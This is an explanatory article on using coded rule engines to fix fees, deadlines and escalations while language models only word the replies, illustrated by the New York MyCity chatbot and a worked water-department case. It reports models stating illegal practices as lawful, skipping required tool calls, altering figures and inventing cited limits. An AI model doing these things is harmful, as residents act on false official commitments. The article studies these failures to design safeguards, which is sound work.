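# Deterministic constraints on language model outputs in public-sector services

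## Why separate what a public assistant says from what it decides?

Deterministic constraints on language models are rules, written in ordinary program code, that limit what an automated assistant can decide on behalf of the organisation that runs it. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text, such as the one behind ChatGPT. In a public service designed this way, the model reads a resident's message and drafts a courteous reply, while the coded rules determine anything binding, including the fee on the account, the deadline, the handover to a member of staff and a repair visit. Staff can read these rules, test them and change them one at a time, which they cannot do with the billions of numbers inside a model.

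New York City launched an assistant without that division, the MyCity chatbot, in September 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on some 2,000 city web pages to answer business owners' questions about rules and permits. In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported on its answers to ordinary questions. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* describes answers that employers could take a share of workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal, with rare exceptions for refusing vouchers.

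The city kept the chatbot online and rewrote the notice on its page. The new notice described the chatbot as a beta product and warned users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

Auditors examined New York City's chatbot late in 2025. The Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes how the chatbot refused a question about business trash disposal the first time and answered it in detail the second. Typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the reply. A question about summer camps failed when it ended in "kid 5 year old" but succeeded with "5 year old kid". The auditors expected this problem to most affect people with learning disabilities or with English as a second language. The city put the chatbot's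 accuracy above 95 per cent, but the auditors recalculated it for August 2025 and got between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent, depending on the week. Even at 95 per cent, about 110 of the 2,200 questions asked that July and August would have received a bad answer. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among budget savings. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

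This chatbot could not decide anything, and the business portal around it could not process licence applications. Any harm the chatbot did therefore came from what it wrote on an official website.

Models have improved a great deal since MyCity began in 2023, but they still misstate official facts. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six current models 15 common voter questions about each of ten US states in June 2026, with web search switched on. Of the 900 English answers, 29 per cent were incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and 12 per cent were outdated or plainly wrong. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave complete and correct answers 89 per cent of the time, and the weakest, Meta's Muse Spark, did so 61 per cent of the time. Five of the six gave the deadline for fixing a mismatched signature on an Arizona mail ballot as five business days after the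 election, when the law for 2026 allows five calendar days. The researchers picked states with contested or recently changed rules and ran each question once, so these figures describe hard cases. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports better results on questions about three states. Verifiable errors from ChatGPT and Google's AI answers fell from 7 or 8 per cent in autumn 2025 to none in early 2026. Many of those answers still left things out, and ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in only 39 per cent of them.

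Error rates depend on the test and seem to be falling, so a case for coded rules based on error rates alone would weaken as models improve. A more durable reason is that a public body must be able to state in advance what it will charge a person in given circumstances, and then charge the next person in those circumstances the same. A high average score does not guarantee this. A public body could avoid the problem by not using language models. Ted Ross, the chief information officer of Los Angeles, told reporters that his city's chatbots did not rely on them and that staff closely curated the content, according to Fortune (2024). But this approach gives up a language model's main strength, which is handling whatever a worried person types.

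### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that any temperature above zero allows some randomness, while at zero the software in theory always picks the most likely token. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different word near the start can change the rest of a reply, which is how the same question about trash can get two different answers.

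Developers add two things to this core. The first is retrieval, a search step in which software finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and places them in the model's input beside the question. Retrieval helps. In the election test, only a third of the answers that cited no source were complete. But the model must still infer the answer from the passage. In *Fight City Hall*, Wilkins describes a MyCity answer that cited official information about reporting tips and then concluded that "you are allowed to take a portion of your worker's tips".

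The other addition is the tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. To open a work order, for example, the model outputs a function name, an address and a fault type, and the city's maintenance system creates the order. Once a model can make tool calls, a badly chosen token can cancel a charge or send a crew to the wrong street, as well as misinform someone.

### Repeating an answer and following a rule

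A deterministic rule is a written condition, run as code, that always gives the same result for the same facts, such as "If the account has had no other late fee in the past 24 months, waive this one." Setting a language model's temperature to zero may not make its output as consistent.

In practice even the repetition is unreliable. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. Special software, which keeps the arithmetic the same however the server batches its requests, made all 1,000 identical; such settings cost roughly a third of the system's throughput. Fu (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, found that the token probabilities themselves shift between runs on graphics processors, except where they are already close to 0 or 1, so the variation lands on the close calls.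 And some models, GPT-5 among them, do not let the user set the temperature at all, as *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes. (That paper also found GPT-5's success rate close to 96 per cent in each of three runs. Varying output need not mean varying quality.)

Even a perfectly repeatable model is guaranteed to return the same output only for the same text, whereas a rule returns the same result for the same facts. Two neighbours with identical billing histories will complain about their late fees in different words. A rule that uses only their billing histories will treat them alike. The model may still waive one fee and uphold the other, and will do so every time the neighbours send those messages. The auditors' "NYC" and "nyc" example is a smaller case of the same problem.

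A deterministic rule can still be wrong. A program that still contained Arizona's old signature deadline would give every voter the same wrong date until somebody edited it. The New York auditors urged the city to build automatic checks of age and household income into its online childcare application because 46 per cent of applications had been ineligible. City officials objected that the state allows exceptions, including on age for children with special needs and on income for homeless families. A check that rejected applicants on age and income alone would turn these families away every time. The auditors replied that a check could alert staff and leave the decision to them. When a coded rule is wrong, though, a person can find the mistake in a particular line and correct it once for everyone.

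### A message about sewage, oxygen and a late fee

A resident of an invented city writes to its water department one evening. Sewage is rising in her basement. Her father, who lives with her, is on oxygen. The city has also charged her a $45 late fee.

Three of the city's rules apply:

- The city waives a customer's first late fee in any 24 months.
- Sewage inside a home brings a crew within four hours.
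- If a person at home depends on medical equipment, a member of staff takes over the conversation at once.

The results follow mechanically. A crew must arrive within four hours, and a staff member takes over now. She must still pay the fee because the city already waived one for her eight months ago.

She did not mention the earlier waiver, which is recorded in the billing system, and may well have forgotten it. Anyone going by her message alone would be inclined to waive the $45 fee, and so might a model whose training rewarded helpful replies. She mentions the oxygen only in passing and does not ask for a person, but it matters most for how quickly somebody picks up her case. Some people may find the decision on the fee harsh on such an evening. If the city agrees, it can write an exception for emergencies that applies to every household in her position.

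### Acknowledgement and commitment

The reply to this resident serves two purposes, acknowledgement and commitment. An acknowledgement recognises her request and feelings without settling anything. A commitment is a statement or act by which the service binds itself or the resident, such as charging a fee, issuing a refund, setting a deadline, handing the case to staff or sending a crew.

| Sentence in the reply | Kind | What it settles |
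|---|---|---|
| "That sounds frightening, especially with your father at home." | Acknowledgement | Nothing |
| "You've also asked about the $45 late fee." | Acknowledgement | Nothing; it restates her request |
| "A crew will be with you by 11:40 tonight." | Commitment | Binds the city to a time |
| "The $45 fee remains payable." | Commitment | Binds the resident to pay |
| "I can see why the fee feels unfair." | Acknowledgement, just | Nothing, though "the fee was unfair" would concede the dispute |
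| "Help is on the way." | Commitment | Asserts that the city has sent someone |
| "We'll sort this out." | Borderline | Depends on what she takes "this" to be |

A neighbour who says "we'll sort this out" is offering comfort, but the same sentence from a water department could mean that a crew is coming, that the fee will be waived, or only that somebody will read the message. A resident who reads it might stop calling plumbers, leave the bill unpaid, or keep her father in the house when she would otherwise have moved him. If a sentence would lead a reasonable person to act differently, it is safer to treat it as a commitment and leave it out of the reply unless a rule has already produced what it promises. This test does not determine whether a court would hold the city to the sentence.

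### An older division of labour

Engineers were separating content from wording long before language models could hold a conversation. In the 1990s they built systems that turned data into weather reports and business letters. *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (Reiter, 1996) divides the work of almost all such systems into three tasks. The system first decides what information to communicate and in what order. It then plans the sentences, for example by joining "Sam has high blood pressure" and "Sam has low blood sugar" into one statement, replacing a repeated name with "she", or adding "also". Last, it applies the grammar. Reiter observed that sentence planning makes a text more fluent without changing its information content. Where a system needs only a few types of sentence, Reiter thought a template, a prewritten reply with blanks for the values, would often be enough.

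Reiter and Robert Dale expanded the scheme into a textbook, *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*, in 2000. Horacek's review of the book lists the phases as document planning, microplanning and surface realisation. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes the process more simply as deciding what to say and then how to say it. For the resident with the flooded basement, the first stage would produce three items (a crew within four hours, a staff member now, and $45 still due), and the second would turn them into a letter.

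Those letters tended to sound stiff. *A Hybrid Natural Language Generation System Integrating Rules and Deep Learning Algorithms* (2020) lists identical output for identical input as a strength of rule-based generators, and their stiff style as the hardest problem to overcome. Language models overcome it, so a designer would want one for the second stage. A writer on the blog of the company Arria reports that people who start with a single neural network for the whole job often drift back to something like the two-stage plan. Arria uses the older architecture in many of its own products, so it has an interest in the matter.

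The borrowed plan relied on a wording stage that could not add facts. Reiter's sentence planner could merge, shorten and reorder, but it had no operation for adding information. A language model in the same position can add anything, including a promise not authorized by the rules, so a designer who uses one there has to build a separate restriction to prevent such additions.

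## How is the work divided between the model and the rules, and what does that guarantee?

Restricting a reply's wording works only if the service has already decided what the reply may promise. The city's software handles the case of the resident with the flooded basement in six steps. The language model does the first and fifth, and ordinary code does the rest.

### From the message to the reply

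Her message arrives at 7:40 p.m.: "Sewage is coming up in my basement. My dad lives with me and he's on oxygen. And you've charged me a $45 late fee." The host program, the code that calls the model and connects it to the city's other systems, sends the model her message with a short list of questions. The model's task is fact extraction, which means turning free text into the named values that the rules need. It returns three values, each with the words from her message that it is based on.

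```
sewage_in_home      yes   "Sewage is coming up in my basement"
medical_equipment   yes   "he's on oxygen"
disputes_fee        yes   "you've charged me a $45 late fee"
```

The host then checks the form of this answer. Every field must be present, every value must be "yes", "no" or "unclear", and every quotation must occur letter for letter in her message. This check rejects invented quotations, but a misreading can still pass. If she had written that her father was on oxygen until last spring, the model could quote "on oxygen" as evidence that he still is, and the quotation would match her message.

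Some facts come from the city's own records. Her login identifies the account, and the billing system supplies the $45 fee and the earlier late fee that the city waived. The model never handles them, so it cannot introduce errors into them. In the third step, the host passes everything to the rule engine, the program that applies the rules to the facts of a case.

```
SEWER-1     if sewage_in_home = yes
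            then send a crew, due 4 hours after the message arrived

MEDICAL-1   if medical_equipment = yes
            then transfer the case to staff now

FEE-1       if the account had no other late fee in the past 24 months
            then waive this fee
            else the fee stays payable
```

The engine returns three decisions, each with the name of the rule that produced it: a crew by 11:40 p.m. (SEWER-1), a transfer to staff now (MEDICAL-1) and $45 still payable (FEE-1). It also files a record for anyone who questions the result later. *Policy-as-Skill* (2026), a design for auditable decision support, lists what such a record should hold: identifiers for the evidence, version numbers, timestamps, and hashes, which are short codes that show whether somebody has altered a file.

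Fourth, the host carries out the decisions. It opens a work order in the maintenance system, puts the case at the top of the staff queue and leaves the fee on the account. It waits for the work order's number before continuing, because otherwise the reply could promise a crew that nobody has booked.

The model now writes to the resident for the first time. It receives her message again, along with three named placeholders for the crew, the staff transfer and the fee. It might open with "That sounds frightening, especially with your father at home" and arrange the placeholders below. The host replaces them with fixed sentences, so the model cannot change "by 11:40" to "very soon".

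The sixth step checks that each of the three gaps appears exactly once in the finished draft and that the model has not added a number, date or promise of its own. If the draft fails, the host discards it and sends a template, which is duller but contains the same three commitments. Code can easily count gaps and find digits, but recognising a promise in free prose is much harder.

### A catalogue of couplings

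People who write about chatbots also use "hybrid" in another sense. *Evaluating chatbot architectures for public service delivery* (2025) uses expert judgement to rate four idealised designs against fifteen criteria, and finds a hybrid the most balanced. That hybrid is a model with retrieval, so the system would look up the city's late-fee policy but the model would still apply it.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, use the word for systems in which executable rules do the deciding. Their catalogue describes thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules, most of them drawn from applications of FrameX, a rule engine with which they work at the University of St. Gallen. Each pattern combines some of four moves:

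- **Request.** A rule whose conditions hold calls a model or another tool. The model sees only what the rule puts into the call.
- **Receipt.** The answer comes back as a set of dated facts about that call.
- **Accept.** A rule turns a proposal in the receipt into a fact, refuses it with a reason, or leaves the matter unknown.
- **Ask.** A rule produces a question for a person, or names the evidence that would settle an open point.

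In the basement case, "he's on oxygen" is at first a proposal in a receipt. A rule must accept it as a fact before MEDICAL-1 can use it.

The catalogue also sets out five invariants, properties that every combination of patterns must keep:

1. Model text is data. The engine never runs rules or code from a model until a check has admitted them.
2. Every model answer is a dated observation. The system keeps it with the prompt, the model and the inputs, so that staff can replay the case.
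3. Rules decide which statements count, which step comes next and when a task is complete.
4. Acceptance rests on evidence that a rule can check, such as a quotation. The model's stated confidence is only a number on file.
5. Failures stay distinct. A call that fails, a reply in the wrong format, an "unclear" judgement and a fact that nobody knows are four different results.

The last of these matters because a program might wrongly store "no" when the model times out on the oxygen question. MEDICAL-1 would then find nobody who depends on medical equipment, and no one would pick up the case.

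Six of the thirteen patterns bear directly on a service like the water department's.

| Pattern | The model's part | The rules' part | What Handschuh and colleagues measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as Sensor | Turns text into proposed facts | Accept or reject each fact | Across 100 agreements, 10 of 10 questions right with rules; a model alone got none of 6 exhaustive lists exactly right |
| Model Selects, Rules Write | Picks passages and writes words around values | Supply passages and values word for word | Nothing of their own |
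| Model Proposes, Rules Dispose | Proposes an action | Admit it, refuse it with a reason, or narrow it | One demonstration run |
| Rules Steer the Model | Phrases questions and judges answers | Decide what to ask, and when | 770 of 770 simulated interviews right |
| Division by Competence | Assesses the cases that the rules leave open | Decide the rest; pass open cases to a person | One demonstration run |
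| Fail-Safe Union | Gives a verdict that can only make the outcome stricter | Combine all verdicts and treat silence as a reason for caution | Nothing of their own |

The patterns that would govern a fee or a repair crew have been tested the least. For two of them, "Model Selects, Rules Write" and "Fail-Safe Union", the catalogue reports figures from hackathon entries, which Handschuh and colleagues did not rerun.

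The paper's most informative experiment concerns Rules Steer the Model. It simulated intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. In one version a rule base chose each next step, and in the other a model applied the same rules by itself. The two versions performed similarly up to 48 questions, with the model alone right in at least 58 of 60 runs at each length. The model alone was right in only 39 of 60 runs at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. Of its 50 errors at those two lengths, 45 were unsafe.

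On this evidence, a good model could probably apply the water department's three rules from a prompt, so accuracy alone would not justify a hybrid. In another test, a review of five clean documents, a model alone was right 12 times out of 12 and cost less than half as much as the hybrid. Handschuh and colleagues say a model alone is as good or better in such cases. They recommend a hybrid when the decision needs an audit trail, when some actions must never happen, or when staff must check a change to the rules before it takes effect. They also recommend one for long rule sets and weaker models. A city that bills people and sends out crews has the first three needs, even if it has few rules.

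### Who calls whom

In the basement example, the host runs a fixed sequence and calls the model twice as a subroutine. The host also calls the model in all thirteen patterns in the catalogue. Handschuh and colleagues chose this arrangement for accountability and note that most published systems do the opposite. In those systems, the model runs the conversation and calls the rules as a tool when it needs them.

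The advantage of the clerk's way of working is that a model in charge of the conversation can follow a resident who changes the subject. She may ask whether the crew will need access to her neighbour's yard, then return to the fee, then ask what to do about the carpet. A fixed sequence can only refuse questions its designers did not foresee, or pass her to a person.

A model in charge may never open the fee table. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that each required a tool, whose answer contradicted a figure that a model might remember from training. The models failed to make a valid call in 12 to 29 per cent of tasks, depending on the model. Ignoring the answer after a call was rarer, at under 6 per cent for all but two older Llama models, one of which did so 30 per cent of the time. The best model, Grok-4.3, called the tool and used the result faithfully in 86 per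 cent of tasks. Many of the 19 were small or mid-sized, and stronger models may well skip fewer calls. The tasks were also designed to mislead the models. But late fees could mislead a model even without such a design, because plenty of companies waive the first one, and the model could answer the resident from that general pattern without consulting FEE-1.

A model has more chances to miss a necessary tool call when a procedure is longer. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six models followed manuals for airlines, shops, telephone companies and other settings, in 285 tasks with five runs each. Of the 10,895 failed checks, 76 per cent failed because a necessary tool call was missing. Weaker models also tended to change a record before looking anything up. At the water department, that would mean opening a work order before confirming the address.

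A designer can force the model to call the rules, so that code decides whether they are consulted. Alternatively, a gate, which admits or refuses each proposed action, can run the rules whether or not the model has consulted them. Neither measure stops the model from writing "your fee is waived" in a reply, because it needs no tool to do so.

When the rules call the model, the weak point is the code around the rules. Handschuh and colleagues describe two related faults, both of which an auditor would miss by looking only at the rule file. They found the first, the Silent Rule Override, in a comparison system from the hackathon. A function in the host rewrote a model's judgement before the rules read it. It settled "unclear" answers by matching patterns in the text, and it recorded "yes" if the model was unreachable. The rules then ran correctly on the altered answer. The second fault, the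 Decorative Check, occurs when the system computes and stores a test result that no rule reads.

The rules-first direction is easier to audit because each step records its result at a known point in the sequence. In a telephone-triage test with simulated callers, the hybrid at first did worse than a model alone, getting 243 of 280 runs right against the model's 274. Its errors were easy to find because the stored verdicts and reasons showed that they all came from one fault in the model call that judged callers' answers. After that fault was corrected, the hybrid got 278 of 280 runs right, and 199 of 200 with new callers, which put it level with the model alone.

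Using a second model as the checker loses much of this guarantee. *SOCpilot* (2026), which tests AI-drafted responses to security incidents against an organisation's policy, compares three places to put that policy. A policy in the prompt leaves no repeatable audit trail, and its effect can change when the supplier updates the model. A model acting as judge produces a structured verdict, but the verdict may vary between runs. *SOCpilot* uses a rule engine, which records the type of each violation and is unaffected by supplier changes as long as the policy files stay the same. The case for the rule engine is an argument about design, and an organisation would still have to write its policy as rules before using one.

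### A pilgrim assistant and a building assistant

*KumbhDoot* (Sakalkar, Singh and Raskar, 2026) describes an assistant for pilgrims at the Kumbh Mela in Nashik, India, one of a series of religious gatherings that bring tens of millions of people to a region within a few weeks. The software calls a language model only when coded conditions are met. It first compares each message with questions it has already answered. If one is close enough, it returns the stored answer. Otherwise it looks for emergency phrases, which trigger fixed guidance. It then assigns the message to one of 26 intents by comparing it with about 520 examples, and searches the approved records for that topic.

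Code formats the search records into a reply without using a model when the question is simple, the search result is strong and the answer needs no live data. For example, code alone answers a pilgrim who asks for the location of a bathing place. A model handles more complex requests, such as a plan for the whole visit for a 72-year-old pilgrim with diabetes. The model may use only the records from the search, and code deletes any citation to a record that the search did not return.

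The published algorithm looks up stored answers before it checks for emergencies, so an urgent message that closely resembles an old routine question would get the old answer without being checked for emergency phrases. Sakalkar and colleagues already regard the emergency path as the design's most serious limitation, because keywords miss indirect phrasing and mixed languages, and they write that it cannot be the principal safeguard. They have not yet run a controlled evaluation of any part of the system.

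KumbhDoot's conditions also differ from the water department's rules because they depend on whether two questions are "close enough." The system judges this by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes from each text. The comparison is repeatable, but staff cannot tell from it why one message counted as close and another did not. The system may also handle two pilgrims with the same need differently because they worded their questions differently. A decision made without the generative model therefore does not necessarily follow a rule about facts.

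The building assistant from Messi, Pärn and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Driven Assistant for Human-Centric Building Digital Twin Systems*, comes closer. It answers questions about indoor air at New York University Abu Dhabi. During development, the language model compared sensor readings with published limits by itself, and the team recorded its errors. The model reported airborne chemicals at 0.64 parts per million, below a limit of 0.8, when the actual reading was 1.25 and the actual limit was 0.102. It interpreted an air-quality score of 0 as clean air, although 0 is the worst possible score. When the team instructed it to cite a source for every limit, it cited a real standard for a limit of 0.07 that appeared nowhere in the guideline records.

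The team then moved the comparison into code. One model call sorts the question into one of thirteen types. Code then fetches the readings and limits and computes a verdict for each reading, and a second model call words the answer around those verdicts. The code applies a limit only if it uses the same unit as the reading, and otherwise reports the reading as unrated. If several standards apply, it uses the strictest. If the second model call fails, the code assembles an answer from the evidence and verdicts, so the user still gets a result.

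These failures were recorded in development notes on a fairly small model that ran on local machines, and Messi and colleagues do not present them as a controlled test. In their user study, people finished tasks faster and with less effort than with a conventional interface, but the study tested the new interface as a whole, so it cannot show how much the coded verdicts contributed. The last stage also looks weaker than the middle one. Code removes citations that match no source, but the ban on introducing new limits depends largely on the second prompt, and the invented 0.07 had appeared after a stricter prompt.

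### The guarantee and its five conditions

Write *x* for the facts of a case, *v* for the version of the rules and *f* for the rule engine. The decision *d* is then

*d* = *f*(*x*, *v*)

For the resident, *x* contains the sewage, the oxygen, the time of her message and her billing history, and *d* consists of a crew by 11:40 p.m., a transfer to staff now and $45 payable. The engine is deterministic, so the same *x* and *v* always give the same *d*. Every commitment that she receives equals the one in *d*, provided that five conditions hold:

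1. **Full coverage.** Every commitment passes through the rules.
2. **Neutral wording.** The wording of the reply adds no commitment.
3. **True facts.** *x* is true.
4. **Sound rules.** The rules in version *v* are correct, current and lawful.
5. **Actual execution.** The service carries out the action that the rules decided on.

What she receives matches *d* if coverage is full, the wording is neutral and the decision is actually carried out. The decision itself is right if the facts are true and the rules are sound, but the equation ensures neither. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based security system for AI tool calls, likewise notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness".

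The letter *v* identifies the version of the rules, because rules change. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a model helps turn legislation into numbered sets of rules, but no model takes part when the system later decides a case. A newer model might draft different rules from the same law, but those rules would take effect only as a new version, after tests. A supplier's model update therefore cannot change anyone's bill unnoticed.

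The resident loses the protection if any one of the five conditions fails, and each can fail while the other four hold. If each condition held in 99 per cent of cases and the failures were independent, all five would hold in about 95 per cent of cases.

Suppose she writes back and asks whether she can pay the $45 next month. The city has no rule on extra time, but the model answers "of course". This answer sets a new deadline that never went through the engine, so the billing system has no record of it and adds another late fee. Full coverage has failed, and the engine's records don't include the conversation that caused the problem.

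The reply could also state all three decisions correctly and then add, "Please don't worry about the bill for now." The model may have produced this as reassurance, but she reads it as permission not to pay. The decision record will show $45 payable under the right rule, so anyone checking the case will have to read the letter itself to find out why she disagrees.

A false fact introduces an error before the rules run. If the model overlooks the oxygen and returns "no" for medical equipment, MEDICAL-1 is not triggered and the case waits in the ordinary queue. The engine has applied its rules correctly, and replaying the case will give the same result because the stored fact is still wrong.

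The rules can also be out of date. Suppose that in the spring the council shortened the waiver period from 24 months to six, but nobody updated FEE-1. Her earlier late fee is eight months old, so under the council's decision the city should waive this one. But the city still bills her, and every other household in her position, because FEE-1 has the old period.

Finally, the maintenance system may accept the work order and return a number while the only night crew is at a burst main across town. The host receives the number and sends the reply, in which every sentence matches *d*. No crew arrives at 11:40. The resident is still waiting because the city told her to expect one. Otherwise, she would have taken her father to her sister's house hours earlier.

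## How can a fee reach the resident unaltered?

The rule engine has decided that the resident with the flooded basement still owes $45. A language model helps to write the reply telling her so, and it could write $54 or "about $50", or leave the fee out. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, treats this as a presentation problem because the error arises after the system has found the right value. Solatorio cites a test in which researchers gave a model an altered drug dose and the model sometimes "corrected" it to a different one. A model could do the same to an unusually high or low late fee.

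Five techniques guard against this. The table lists them from strictest to loosest, each with a wrong reply that it would let through.

| Technique | What it excludes | A wrong reply that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template without a model | All wording that staff did not write | "Your $45 late fee remains payable", if the record holds the wrong fee |
| Gap that code fills | A changed fee, or a second one in digits | "Good news: you no longer owe $45" |
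| Required decision word | A reply that leaves the decision out | "The fee is no longer payable", if the required word is "payable" |
| Figures must occur in the record | An invented amount | "Your late fee is $120", if the record lists $120 for something else |
| Second reader | Whatever a second model notices | An error that the second model also misses |

With a template or a gap, the model never writes the fee. Code checks the decision word and the figures after the model has written the text. The second reader is also a model, so it can misread.

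### Writing around a gap

A template for the late fee could be "Your late fee of [amount] remains payable", with the amount copied from the billing system. The wording is stiff, but leaving out the language model need not reduce accuracy. Handschuh and colleagues mention a question-answering system for statistics, built at a hackathon in October 2026, in which rules alone matched a 70-billion-parameter model on the main test set.

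Their pattern "Model Selects, Rules Write" gives the model a little more freedom. In their example program, an applicant for a master's degree needs to know the application fee, which is CHF 250. The host sends the model the words "the application fee" but not the amount. The model returns one piece of text to go before the amount and another to go after it. Code then searches both pieces for the digits 0 to 9. If it finds none, it inserts "CHF 250" between them to form a sentence. If it finds any, it rejects the wording and records the reason.

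The program handles quotations similarly. Code assigns a number to each passage of the admission rules, the model answers with numbers only, and code prints the chosen passages word for word. A requirement the model made up has no number, so it cannot appear. The model can still choose a passage that does not answer the question, but the applicant reads the official wording and may notice the mistake.

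The digit test is crude. It would reject a harmless mention of a 24-hour telephone line, and also "You've also asked about the $45 late fee", which only restates what the resident wrote. It would accept "forty-five dollars" or "we have halved your fee". A developer could add a list of number words, but the test would then reject more drafts. The water department still needs a test of this kind because the model receives the resident's message, which contains the figure, again when it drafts the reply.

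How much text the code inserts also matters. If it inserts only "$45", the model can write "you no longer owe" in front of it. The water department prevents this by using placeholders for whole sentences, though the model could still add a promise that contains no figures next to them.

Another hackathon entry, a generator for civil-protection alerts, provides the best evidence that gaps work. Code laid out each alert and locked the official term for the hazard, and a model filled the remaining gaps. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the official term and all the facts appeared word for word in 99 per cent of 120 alerts, compared with 45 per cent when the same model translated freely. A 70-billion-parameter model managed 98 per cent with gaps and 71 per cent without. On this measure, the smaller model with gaps did much better than the larger one without them.

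The alerts outside the 45 per cent were not necessarily wrong, because a free translation can state a fact correctly in other words. This system also used a weaker form of the pattern than the CHF 250 program, because the model received the facts and code checked them afterwards. The figures come from the developers, and Handschuh and colleagues have run their CHF 250 program only on recorded answers.

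### What a schema guarantees

Companies that sell access to models offer a feature that looks like a simpler solution. The developer supplies a schema, which specifies the fields the output must contain, the type of each field and, where useful, a closed list of permitted values. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide, the output will then always follow the schema, with no missing field and no value outside a closed list. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guide describes a similar guarantee for field types and required fields.

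Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit a schema. Suppose the schema has a "decision" field that permits only "payable" or "waived". Software converts the schema into a set of states that track what may come next. When the model reaches this field, the software rules out all tokens that cannot continue one of the two words and picks from the rest. The model therefore cannot misspell the decision or invent a third option. It can still output "waived" for a fee that remains payable, because the schema permits both values.

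Schemas are also weak at limiting amounts. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, structured outputs do not support numerical constraints for those models, so a developer cannot use them to cap a fee at $45. A schema that allows only the value $45 would force the right figure, but code that already contains the figure can print it without using a model.

Experiments show the same gap between form and content. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or preparing tool calls. Without constraints, four models followed the schema in 78.6 to 92.9 per cent of tasks and the fifth in all of them; with constraints, all five always followed it. The constraints also fixed some content. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and once the schema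 forced them to write numbers, every value on that receipt was right.

Other errors remained. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model prepared only the search. This incomplete answer was valid because the schema required only at least one call. Another model prepared both calls and got full marks, although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." At the water department, a schema that required "at least one decision" would likewise accept a reply that stated the fee but left out the crew.

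A schema adds little if a model already gets the format right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test of tool calls with four families of models. The Llama and Mistral models produced valid calls every time without a schema, and adding one changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. For one Qwen model, the schema raised the share of valid calls by 15.5 points but accuracy by only 5.5.

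Larger models also put wrong values into valid fields. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answering questions by filling in a schema from a text that contained the answer. The models nearly always followed the schema, but the best got 83.0 per cent of the values exactly right on ordinary text and 23.7 per cent on long meeting transcripts. The scoring was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American". The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so newer models in normal use would probably do better. Singh and colleagues warn that an invented value is harder to spot in a valid field than in prose, because it looks structurally correct.

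A schema is still useful because the host program needs the extracted facts and the two pieces of text around a gap in a predictable format. But output can match the schema even when the facts are false or the text is harmful.

### Checking for a decision word

If the model writes the whole sentence, code can at least check that the sentence states the decision. Handschuh and colleagues demonstrate this with an applicant, Nora, who asks whether the university has admitted her. The rules produce either "admitted" or "not admitted", and the model turns the result into a friendly sentence. The host searches the sentence for the exact wording of the decision and rejects any sentence that lacks it.

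If the rules admitted Nora but the model wrote that she was not admitted, the sentence would pass the search, because "not admitted" contains "admitted". Handschuh and colleagues advise developers to also ask the model for the decision in a separate field, and to check that the field exactly matches the rules' decision. This helps when the model has misunderstood the decision. But the model could still fill in the field correctly and get the decision wrong in the sentence, which is the only part Nora reads.

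A city would have the same difficulty with "waived", because "we have not waived your fee" also contains that word. Including a decision word also doesn't ensure that the amount is correct, so the amount needs a separate check.

### The Tlaxcala service desk

*Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (Cruz Degante, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a check in a public service. It describes an assistant on the official website of Tlaxcala, a state in central Mexico. The assistant covers 1,143 procedures, including the cost and requirements of each, and keeps the telephone numbers of 924 offices in a separate directory. Because Cruz Degante both designed and evaluated the system, two state analysts who had not worked on the software audited its answers independently of each other to reduce bias.

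The system logged 380 messages between 15 February and 15 April 2026, or about six a day. Code answered 340 of them (89.47 per cent) from templates, and a language model wrote the other 40 answers.

Of the 340 template replies, 198 gave the resident a procedure's record, a stored answer or a guide. These made up about half of all messages. In another 48, the system declined the request, usually because it concerned a federal or municipal service, and in 30 it offered a menu. The study counts the remaining 64 as direct answers, but they were probably menus too, because they came from a component that offers a choice between similar procedures.

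Three barriers protect the fees. The first is the template, into which code copies the cost from the official record. When a model writes the answer, the second barrier is an instruction to take everything from the record, at temperature zero. The model is a small one with 3 billion parameters. The third barrier is a check in code on the finished answer:

*pass*(*y*, *d*) = 1 if *N*<sub>$</sub>(*y*) ⊆ *N*(*d*), and 0 otherwise

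Here *y* is the answer and *d* is the record the system retrieved. *N*<sub>$</sub>(*y*) is the set of amounts of money in the answer, including multiples of the UMA, a unit that Mexican law uses to set fees and fines. *N*(*d*) is the set of numbers in the record. ⊆ means everything in the first set must also be in the second. If the fee in the record is 450 pesos, an answer with "450 pesos" passes and one with "540 pesos" fails. When an answer fails, the system sends the template instead.

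As written, the formula extracts only amounts of money from the answer but every number from the record. Records also contain response times and telephone numbers, so an invented fee of 15 pesos could pass because the record lists a response time of 15 days. A developer could fix this by comparing the answer only with the record's cost field. The formula also doesn't check deadlines in the answer, so it would miss a wrong one.

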